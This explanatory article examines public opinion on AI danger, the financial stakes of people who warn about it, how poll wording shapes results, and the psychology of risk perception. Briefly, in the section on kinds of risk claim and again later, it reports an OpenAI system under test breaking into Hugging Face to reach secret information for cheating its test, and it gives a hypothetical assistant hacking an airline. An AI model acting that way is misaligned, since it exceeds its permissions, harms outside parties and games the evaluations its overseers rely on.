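# Public Opinion on AI Danger and the Financial Interests of Those Who Warn About It

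## What is the dispute over AI warnings about, and who takes part?

The dispute over AI warnings is about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and whether the people who call it dangerous should be believed. It grew as chatbots such as ChatGPT came into ordinary use from late 2022. It differs from older disputes over risky products because some of the people giving the warnings make the product. Tobacco companies denied for decades that cigarettes kill, but executives and engineers at frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have said publicly that their product might kill everybody.

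In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Nolan (2026) reported the remark in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Nolan also wrote that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion.

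Customers usually believe a car dealer who says a car's brakes are unsafe, because saying so loses him the sale. It is much less clear that Hubinger's remark loses Anthropic anything, since a machine powerful enough to end the world also sounds powerful enough to be worth a great deal of money. Some critics dismissed earlier warnings as a way to drum up excitement about the industry, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). The engineers may instead simply be frightened and honest. The public has to choose between these explanations, though few people can check the technical claim for themselves.

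### Two texts from 2023

The dispute took its present shape in the spring of 2023, when two short public texts gathered famous signatures. One was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months the training of AI systems" that were "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, it said, governments should impose a moratorium. The letter gave its reasons as questions, asking whether to let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and risk losing control of civilisation. It said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions.

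Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, a week after the date on the letter, and the Future of Life Institute has since recorded 31,810. They include Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; and Elon Musk. Emad Mostaque and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture, also signed. Roose (2023) pointed out in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few people from the leading laboratories did.

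Two months later the heads of those laboratories signed a much shorter statement, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio, Bill Gates and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, who had just left Google. Roose reported more than 350 signatories that day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that nobody from the leadership of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed.

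Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had kept the statement short to unite experts who disagreed about particular dangers and remedies. DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the statement did not say what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it. Laboratory heads could sign it without promising anything in particular, while signing the pause letter would have meant promising to stop work. DW also noted that Altman, a frequent advocate of regulation, had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI rules and had then partly withdrawn the threat.

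### Four kinds of risk claim

A risk claim is a public statement that AI causes or may cause a particular harm. Two people who warn about AI may have quite different harms in mind. Most risk claims fall into one or more of four categories.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues a goal in ways its makers did not want and cannot easily stop. For example, a software assistant told to find its owner a cheaper flight might break into the airline's computers and change the price. In a similar case in July 2026, an OpenAI system under test hacked into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share code. OpenAI said the system had reached secret information it could use to cheat the test, ABC News reported.

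Deliberate misuse occurs when someone sets out to cause harm with an AI system and the system follows the user's instructions. For example, a criminal might have a chatbot write a program that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays a ransom. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons.

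Economic disruption covers the effects on work and income, such as when a firm buys accounting software and dismisses its bookkeeper. Some prominent people warn of it, and others deny it. JD Vance, the US vice president, told a summit in Paris that AI "is not going to replace human beings" and that too many of the industry's leaders "miss the point" when they talk about that fear, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

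Present harms are those already under way, such as fraud, bias, deepfakes (fabricated pictures or recordings of real people), lost jobs and harm to children. For example, screening software that learned from biased records can keep a woman's application from reaching a human reader.

These categories overlap. Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption are defined by their cause, but present harms are defined by when they happen, so a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice for a phone call is both deliberately misusing AI and doing a present harm. Existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, can also have more than one of these causes. DW summarised four routes by which Bengio thought an AI might come to act against humanity. In one, a malicious person gives the order, which is misuse. The other three are losses of control: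 a badly specified goal, a damaging intermediate step towards a harmless goal, and a kind of evolutionary pressure that favours selfish systems.

Much of the ill feeling among people who regard AI as dangerous arises because these claims compete for attention. When Hinton began to speak about human survival, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, objected that discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography were already hurting people. She told O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off". Hendrycks answered, in the press release for the extinction statement, that industry and governments must deal with both present harms and threats to human survival.

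### The speakers and their stakes

An economic stake is anything worth money that a speaker gains or loses by being believed: shares, salary, sales, grants, donations or audience income. Both people who play up the danger of AI and people who play it down have such stakes.

- Executives of frontier developers draw salaries and often hold shares, whose value depends on how powerful, how safe and how heavily regulated buyers expect the product to be.
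- Employees with shares gain from a high valuation much as their employers do, though a public warning may also put their jobs at risk.
- Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell the processors on which AI runs and would lose orders if alarm slowed the industry down.
- Investors profit when the companies they have backed grow, and they lose when new rules cost those companies more than they cost competitors.
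- Academics depend on salaries, research grants and reputation, and some also advise AI companies or own part of one.
- Campaign groups live on donations and grants, which donors give more readily to a cause that looks urgent.
- Journalists work for outlets that sell subscriptions and advertising, and a frightening headline can bring in readers.
- Content creators, who publish videos, podcasts or newsletters on their own account, earn money from advertisers, subscribers and sponsors, some of whom may want a particular message.

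One person can appear on several lines of that list. Hinton was a professor and a Google employee, and he also invested in Cohere, an AI company. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told O'Brien that talk of AI systems seizing nuclear weapons harmed practical policy work. Hinton gave his warnings even though he stood to profit from the success of Gomez, who regarded warnings like his as fearmongering. A financial stake shows which position would benefit a speaker, but it is a poor predictor of what the speaker will say.

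### Credibility, frames and salience

Source credibility is how expert and how trustworthy an audience judges a speaker to be. With AI, the two judgments often differ. People who train frontier models for a living know far more about them than campaigners or reporters do, but they also have more money at stake in the dispute. Listeners who want an expert without a financial stake have fairly few to choose from.

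The message an audience hears also depends on the frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects the problem, its cause and what should be done. The Hugging Face break-in has been framed in at least two ways. In The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Amodei described a swarm of AI agents behaving as "a fanatically devoted collective" and concluded that the whole industry should slow down. OpenAI described a system going to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", which sounds more like a fault in a test that engineers can repair. Some researchers disliked the popular word "rogue" because people had set the system's goal. Nobody in this exchange disputed that the break-in took place.

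Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted, which differs from whether people agree with a statement about it when asked. In its press release, the Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans agreed that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure measures agreement, but it doesn't show how many of those people would have mentioned AI if the interviewer had just asked what worried them.

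### Sincerity, truth and being heard

Arguments about AI warnings tend to mix three separate questions: whether the speaker believes the claim, whether the claim is true, and whether anyone takes notice. A television interview with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, shows how easily this happens. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang accepted concerns about AI safety as legitimate but put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at "0%". He said warnings of doom from the people building AI made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Almost immediately afterward, he said he did not know what their motives were.

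Huang thought the claim was false and concluded that the people making it could not mean it. But people often sincerely believe false things, and what speakers stand to lose by giving a warning is better evidence of their sincerity. A statement against interest is one that would harm the speaker's interests if people believed it. A costly signal is a sacrifice, such as giving up shares, that an insincere person would rarely make. Huang offered no evidence of either kind about the people he accused.

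Even if he was right about them, that would not change the size of the danger, since someone who sells fire insurance can still be right about faulty wiring. Nor would proof of Hubinger's honesty make his 10 percent estimate accurate. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, found that the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent, or 10 percent when the question specified loss of control. Estimates like Hubinger's are therefore not limited to one company's staff, though a whole field can be wrong. Huang sells the chips, which is a reason to check his estimate of zero but does not refute it. The two forecasts do not contradict each other, because Huang was speaking of 2030 and Hubinger of the next ten years.

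Whether the warnings were heard is a question about the listeners. A week before the interview, President Donald Trump told reporters that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen". His disbelief mattered a good deal for policy, but it is not evidence about what AI will do or what Amodei privately thinks.

The opposite shortcut, dismissing a claim because the speaker has an interest in it, is at least as common. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry shapes rules for its own benefit,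 for instance to keep out smaller rivals. Even if the accusation is correct, Clark's reasons for fear still need an answer. The question of financial interest also applies to Sacks, whom Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, identified as a venture capitalist.

### Timeline

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement.
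- 11 February 2025: Vance tells the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future, in words that The Washington Times (2025) reported.
- 14 October 2025: Sacks accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering.
- 28 July 2026: employees of frontier developers ask the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research; Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gives the number of signatures in the title.
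- 7 or 8 September 2026 (reports differ): Jacob Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei calls for a slowdown, and Altman and Musk say they agree.
- 13 September 2026: Trump blames "very negative forces" for fears about AI.
- 19 September 2026: Trump announces plans for an "AI Force" and an AI "czar".
- 20 September 2026: Huang rejects the warnings on CBS.

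## What do ordinary people believe about AI danger?

The American public was uneasy about AI before the quarrel of September 2026. In June, the nonpartisan Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent were equally concerned and excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

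### A jump in 2023, then a turn among the young

When Pew first asked the question in 2021, 37 percent were more concerned than excited. Nearly all of the rise since then came in one year, from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and the two open letters appeared. The figure has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since, through three more years of warnings and the release of far more capable models. Britain had a similar jump. After tracking British opinion for six years, the polling firm YouGov (2023) recorded a 10-point rise in the share who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. British opinion may have changed again in the three years since.

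Americans' average level of concern about AI has held steady, but young adults have become more worried than people aged 50 to 64. In 2021, adults under 30 were the least worried age group, with 31 percent more concerned than excited. That share rose to 42 percent in 2023 and 55 percent in 2026, a majority for the first time. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026.

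Other pollsters have found the same shift among young people. In Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University, reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 31 to 39 percent in the past year, which only returned it to about its 2023 level. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for young people's views, since Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT.

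Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Half described themselves as worried, as did 48 percent of people who use AI every day.

*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll telephone survey of 1,397 adults, found in March 2026 that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, compared with Gallup's 39 percent. Much of the difference probably comes from the answer options. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent chose that answer. Quinnipiac reported only more harm, more good and no opinion. It also asked about people's day-to-day lives in the future, while Gallup asked about society now. Trends are therefore best followed within one pollster's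 results. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, and stood at 53 percent in September.

### How far apart are the parties?

Worry about AI is common in both American parties, but stronger among Democrats. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI. The gap was much wider for those who were "very" concerned, at 49 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans.

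The gap between Democrats and Republicans may be widening on other questions too. At the start of June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to a poll by YouGov (2026) and The Economist. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans called AI's development "too fast". President Trump rejected a slowdown between the two polls, and some of his supporters may have followed him. But different pollsters asking different questions can produce a gap like that even if nobody changes their mind.

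YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to a question asked in both 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

The effect of party loyalty is clearest in answers to questions about government. Pew Research Center asked people how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats.

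### One fear, four questions

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Two weeks earlier, about 63 percent of respondents to a poll for the news site Politico had said there was at least a "moderate" chance of advanced AI destroying humanity. That poll surveyed over 2,000 adults, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). The Russian state news agency Sputnik reports in *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) that the firm Public First ran the poll online from 13 to 15 September, and that 17 percent of respondents thought the disaster almost certain, 46 percent saw a large or moderate risk, 15 percent a small one and 7 percent none.

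The number is much lower on other questions. When the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in early summer, 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing the harm, and 52 percent chose humans while 33 percent chose AI agents.

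One person could consistently be in the majority on some of these questions and the minority on others. For example, a nurse might think there is a one-in-twenty chance that somebody will use AI to design a plague that kills everyone. She would tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, because a one-in-twenty chance of everyone dying is frightening. She would have to decide whether to call that chance "moderate" or small for Politico, and a neighbour with the same estimate may decide differently. She would tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. If asked to choose between human misuse and autonomous AI, she would pick misuse.

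Quinnipiac's survival question measures how people feel about a possibility, which depends on how bad the outcome would be as well as how probable it is. People can therefore worry about an outcome they don't expect. "Could potentially threaten" is also a weaker claim than "will cause", the wording YouGov used in March 2026. YouGov found that 41 percent were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race, though its question did not single out AI. Politico's question measures a rough estimate of the odds, in words that each respondent has to translate into numbers. The Argument's question measures how many people consider the outcome at least "likely".

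The 33 percent measures only a preference between two fears. Respondents had to pick one whether they were terrified of both or only mildly uneasy, so the figure doesn't show that the other two-thirds of Americans are calm about autonomous machines. In the same month, most Americans said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The 73 percent who were concerned about survival did not necessarily fear a machine uprising either. Even if they included everyone who chose autonomous agents, at least 40 percent of adults were concerned about survival but did not choose autonomous agents.

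Headlines tend to blur these distinctions. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented an estimate of the odds as a fear, and Landymore's title went further and described terror. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 citizens in the spring to choose any number of feelings about AI from a list, 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 23 percent "scared". That was before the alarm of September, but people can clearly be concerned about AI without being terrified of it.

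In the longest survey series on extinction, concern has also both risen and fallen. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, for a total of 46 percent. In a smaller YouGov survey from late 2024, described by MarketingProfs, the total was 36 percent. Pew's measure of general concern about AI stayed level over the same period.

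### What people put first

The voters in Jain's poll also named their two most important issues, and 6 percent included AI. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves only about 2 percent who thought extinction likely and did name it. Most of the voters who named AI therefore had some other reason for doing so.

Job loss is probably the most common worry. YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. Given a list of 20 possible harms, 64 percent were worried about job loss, 56 percent about "cognitive dependency" (losing the ability to think for oneself) and 52 percent about misinformation. No other harm worried a majority. More people were worried about criminal use, surveillance and terrorism than about AI "going rogue". Job loss came first in every state and in both parties, worrying 67 percent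 of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans. The sample is large, but people answered before the alarm of 2026.

Giving people a list of harms still prompts them, because they can tick a harm without having to recall it. The closest thing to unprompted answers comes from open-ended interviews that Anthropic held with 81,000 users of its chatbot Claude around the world. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people* explains that Claude then sorted the responses, and that one interview could count under several worries. In a related analysis by Anthropic, one-fifth of respondents raised economic displacement, well below the 64 percent in the larger survey of Americans. Some of the difference must come from who was asked, since Claude users have chosen to use AI and the larger survey includes many people who never use it. In that survey, 54 percent of people who used AI daily at work worried about job loss,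 compared with 70 percent of those who did not use it at all.

Every pollster finds that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2026 the share was 64 percent in YouGov's poll, 70 percent in Quinnipiac's, 71 percent in Pew's and 79 percent in Gallup's. Pew's figure was up from 64 percent in 2024, and Quinnipiac's from 56 percent in April 2025. Quinnipiac found Generation Z, born in 1997 or later, the most pessimistic, at 81 percent, but CBS News (2026) found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect losses.

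People rank job loss first among their fears about AI, but far fewer think their own job is in danger. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30 percent of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21 percent a year earlier. When YouGov asked workers about losing their job or having their hours or salary cut, 36 percent were concerned.

Many Americans worry that AI data centres will raise their electricity bills. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 65 percent said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72 percent gave electricity costs as a reason, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. Nearly half of all adults therefore oppose a local data centre partly because of electricity costs. Quinnipiac supplied the three reasons, so we can't tell how many people would have mentioned electricity costs without prompting.

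In YouGov's March survey on technology in general, 84 percent of respondents were concerned about misinformation and 83 percent about personal privacy, about twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race. In 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of human extinction each concerned more Americans than AI did.

### Too fast, slow down, pause or stop

Polls on the pace of AI seem to differ on how many people want to halt its development. Besides the pollsters already mentioned, Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported a survey with the Harris polling firm, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had published the pause letter, commissioned another.

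| Poll | Choices or proposal | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ortutay and Sanders (AP-NORC), September 2026 | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Too quickly, about the right pace, too slowly, not sure | 63%, 19%, 2%, 16% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
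| Landymore (Politico), September 2026 | Pause because AI is advanced enough, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Axios, 2025 | Slowly and right the first time, or quickly with mistakes | 77%, 23% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |

People who say AI is developing "too fast" don't necessarily support any particular remedy. The share giving this answer was almost the same in Pew and AP-NORC polls seven months apart, even though only Pew reported a "not sure" answer. Pew's unsure respondents seem to be people who would otherwise have chosen one of the other two answers.

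How many people support halting AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as well as stopping, and 30 percent chose to stop. Politico asked people to choose between pausing and continuing, and 48 percent chose to pause. Some of that 48 percent would presumably have chosen slower development if Politico had offered it. Politico also gave a reason for each option. Its reason for pausing was that existing systems are already advanced enough, which people could agree with simply because they are satisfied with their current chatbot.

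Axios's 77 percent is the easiest of these majorities to get, since the question said that the quick option would involve mistakes. Support for a slowdown shrinks when it comes with a drawback. Politico also asked whether people wanted safer systems even if the United States fell behind other countries. According to Sputnik, 43 percent did, while 37 percent preferred to take the risk. Yet 86 percent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People apparently mind an unspecified delay less than losing to a foreign rival.

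When Anthropic asked people in a survey to choose the three measures that would best make AI serve humanity's interests, only 27 percent included slowing development for safety. More chose making companies legally liable for harm (47 percent) and putting safety ahead of growth (44 percent). Most Americans want AI to go more slowly, but the polls show no majority for stopping it when slowing down is also an option. CBS News drew the same conclusion from its September poll.

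### Who pays for the question

Whoever commissions a poll also decides what goes into the questions and which results lead the announcement. For example, in September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress commissioned an online survey of 2,000 adults. One question was whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Sixty-three percent said yes and 17 percent said no, according to Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). Respondents who had never connected AI with chemical weapons had just read about the connection in the question. They also had to judge only whether AI *could* be used dangerously, which is true of almost any powerful tool. Politico's figure for the destruction of humanity is also 63 percent, but the two results have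 little to do with each other.

The Future of Life Institute's proposal of a pause "until safety is proven" is similarly slanted, because opposing it sounds like accepting AI that hasn't been proven safe. This wording may explain much of why the institute's result was well above Politico's 48 percent, though the surveys were also about a year apart.

Companies can also tilt survey results. Anthropic let people choose only three hopes for AI from a list of 17, but as many fears as they liked. Its announcement opened with the 48 percent who hoped for cures for diseases such as cancer, and put the 64 percent who feared for jobs second. Anthropic did warn readers that the two sets of numbers are not comparable. It also described its own policy proposals, including mandatory safety testing, as "relevant to these findings".

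Yet the same company also published results that don't help it sell AI, including that a majority of Americans wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs on most workplace tasks. Its finding that 64 percent worry about job loss is close to what pollsters with no AI product to sell have found on similar questions. Gallup likewise cites research with GSV Ventures, an investor in education technology, which found that young adults had become more negative about AI while adopting it. A sponsor's interest is a good reason to read a poll's wording closely and look for a second poll, but it matters much less if the second poll agrees.

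### Why some people rejected the extinction statement in 2023

Poll percentages give little idea of how people reason about AI danger, and the best record of their reasoning is three years old. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI and 26 percent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the group's follow-up survey of a new sample, in which 31 percent disagreed. The group asked respondents to explain their answers and sorted the objectors' explanations by theme.

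The most common objection, given by 36 percent of those who disagreed, was that other things mattered more. The statement had listed AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, which invited the comparison. One person wrote only "It's not nuclear war bad," and others named climate change. Younger objectors gave this kind of reason more often than older ones, by 43 percent to 28 percent. Many of these people were disputing how AI ranked against other problems, and some might still have supported action against the danger.

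Another 23 percent did not believe that AI would cause extinction, though several feared governments or criminals using it. Twenty-two percent said that AI was not a threat yet. One remembered writing a school paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and another could not get Siri to transcribe a text message correctly. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people concluded from AI's present weakness that nobody needs to worry now, without saying why AI would stay weak or why there would be time to act later.

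Nine percent trusted that AI would remain under human control, often because they believed a program does only what people program it to do. Five percent thought AI was incapable of harm, for instance because it has no feelings, and 3 percent attributed the fear to science fiction. Some of these reasons are weaker now. An assistant that garbles text messages is no longer a good guide to what AI can do, and OpenAI's system broke into Hugging Face without being told to. The objection about priorities has held up better, judging by the 6 percent of voters who put AI among their top two issues.

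Rethink Priorities did not list suspicion of the signatories' motives among its themes. In Politico's September 2026 poll, 26 percent said that AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. But Politico had asked about this, while the objectors in 2023 would have had to bring it up themselves.

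## Why do some AI dangers worry people more than others?

In the 1970s psychologists began to study why people fear some hazards far more than the number of deaths would suggest. Nuclear power frightened Americans more than cars did, although cars were much riskier by engineers' usual measure, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The psychologists' research helps explain why the idea of losing control of AI is so frightening, but it explains less well why people rank job loss first among their worries about AI.

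### Dread and unfamiliarity

*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some participants rated the risk of dying and others the benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a 10, and an item that seemed twice as risky or beneficial a 20. Everyone then rated each item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people took the risk voluntarily, how soon harm followed, how well the people exposed understood the risk, how well science understood it, how far skill or care could protect someone, how new the risk was, whether it killed people singly or in large numbers, whether people felt gut-level dread of it, and how likely an accident was to be fatal. Researchers call this the psychometric approach.

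The nine scales overlapped a good deal. People usually thought that the hazards they dreaded were also deadly, and that new hazards were poorly understood by those exposed to them. Factor analysis, a technique that combines scales that rise and fall together, reduced the nine to two. The first was dread, which was high for hazards that seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening. The second was unfamiliarity, or "unknown risk", which was high for hazards that were new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. In later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), dread also included a lack of control and an unequal split of risks and benefits.

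In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online with 75 Americans (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). They found the same two factors, and participants ranked the 30 risks in much the same order as people had in 1978. The method uses people's ratings to distinguish hazards such as nuclear power and motor vehicles.

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|
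| Common (1) to dreaded (7) | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Kills singly (1) to in large numbers (7) | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| Known precisely to those exposed (1) to unknown (7) | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Of the 30 items, participants rated nuclear power the most dreaded, most likely to be fatal, least voluntary, least controllable and newest, although commercial reactors had been running for more than half a century. Slovic and his colleagues had found the same contrast when they extended the method to about 90 hazards. According to the 1985 article *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, people had few such concerns about cars, even though cars killed far more people every year.

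People do not always want action against the risks they rate highest. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, but on average thought the current level of risk was about acceptable. Cars scored only 50, yet the participants who rated risks wanted cars to be nearly eight times safer. Only 33 people rated the risks, so the exact figures are unreliable. In the 1978 study, however, people did tend to want the biggest reductions in the risks they rated highest.

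### Where AI dangers fall

The surveys of AI discussed below measured risk, benefit and likelihood rather than dread or unfamiliarity, so the position of AI dangers on those two factors is mostly inferred from what the scales mean.

A loss of control that ends in human extinction must rank near the top for dread, since it would be fatal, catastrophic, involuntary and, by definition, beyond anyone's control. It should also score high for unfamiliarity, because it has never happened and experts disagree about whether it could. Job loss probably ranks much lower on dread, as it rarely kills anyone and some workers can retrain. It is also fairly familiar, since machines have been replacing workers for centuries, though software that can write a legal brief is newer. Fraud with a cloned voice should be low on dread, because it hits one household at a time and anyone suspicious can hang up and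 call the real person. Its unfamiliarity is probably moderate, because the crime is old but the technique is new and hard to notice.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) provides some data relevant to these guesses. The researchers surveyed 1,100 German adults and 119 academics who work on AI. Each person was shown 15 scenarios, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years, and rated how likely each was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, so a score of 50 is an average rating and does not mean that half of the people agreed.

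The public gave a risk score of 57 to AI that humans can no longer control and 49 to AI that destroys many jobs, as the dread factor would predict. But AI that destroys humanity scored only 42, probably because people didn't expect it. They rated its likelihood at −20, compared with +46 for the destruction of many jobs. Two privacy scenarios, in which AI supervises people's private lives or knows everything about them, had higher risk scores (67 and 61) than any of these, and people thought both quite likely. Dread seems to influence how bad a danger feels when people think about it, while expectation influences how much it worries them from day to day. That would explain how most Americans can be concerned about human survival and still put jobs first.

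### Judging by feeling

People also judge a technology's risks and benefits by whether their general feeling about it is good or bad, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. Those who like a technology tend to see it as both useful and safe, even though useful things, such as surgery, are often dangerous.

Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson published the best-known test in 2000. In one experiment, students rated the risks and benefits of various technologies and activities, some of them under time pressure. The researchers expected people in a hurry to rely more on their feelings. The hurried students were more inclined to rate a risky item as useless and a useful one as safe. In a second experiment, students read a short text about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described either the risks or the benefits, as either high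 or low. Students who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, though the text had told them nothing about it. Information about risk tended to shift judgments of benefit in the same way. Not every student changed in the predicted direction, but enough did to suggest that feelings linked the two judgments.

Germans' views of AI follow the same pattern. In Brauner and colleagues' survey, the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit was −0.64 among the public, where −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises. Among the academics it was only −0.30. But a correlation can't show that feelings are the cause. A translator who expects AI to take her work, for example, has good reason to see a high risk and a low benefit, however she feels about AI.

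If the heuristic applies to AI, a grievance about AI can make people more afraid of an unrelated danger from it. Someone who resents AI because a data centre has raised his electricity bill may find a machine takeover more plausible, even though a higher bill is not evidence for one.

### From an event to a public alarm

People rarely have direct experience of the larger AI dangers, so most of what they know about them comes from other people. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a sequence of steps in *The Social Amplification of Risk* by which an event can come to have far larger effects or go unnoticed.

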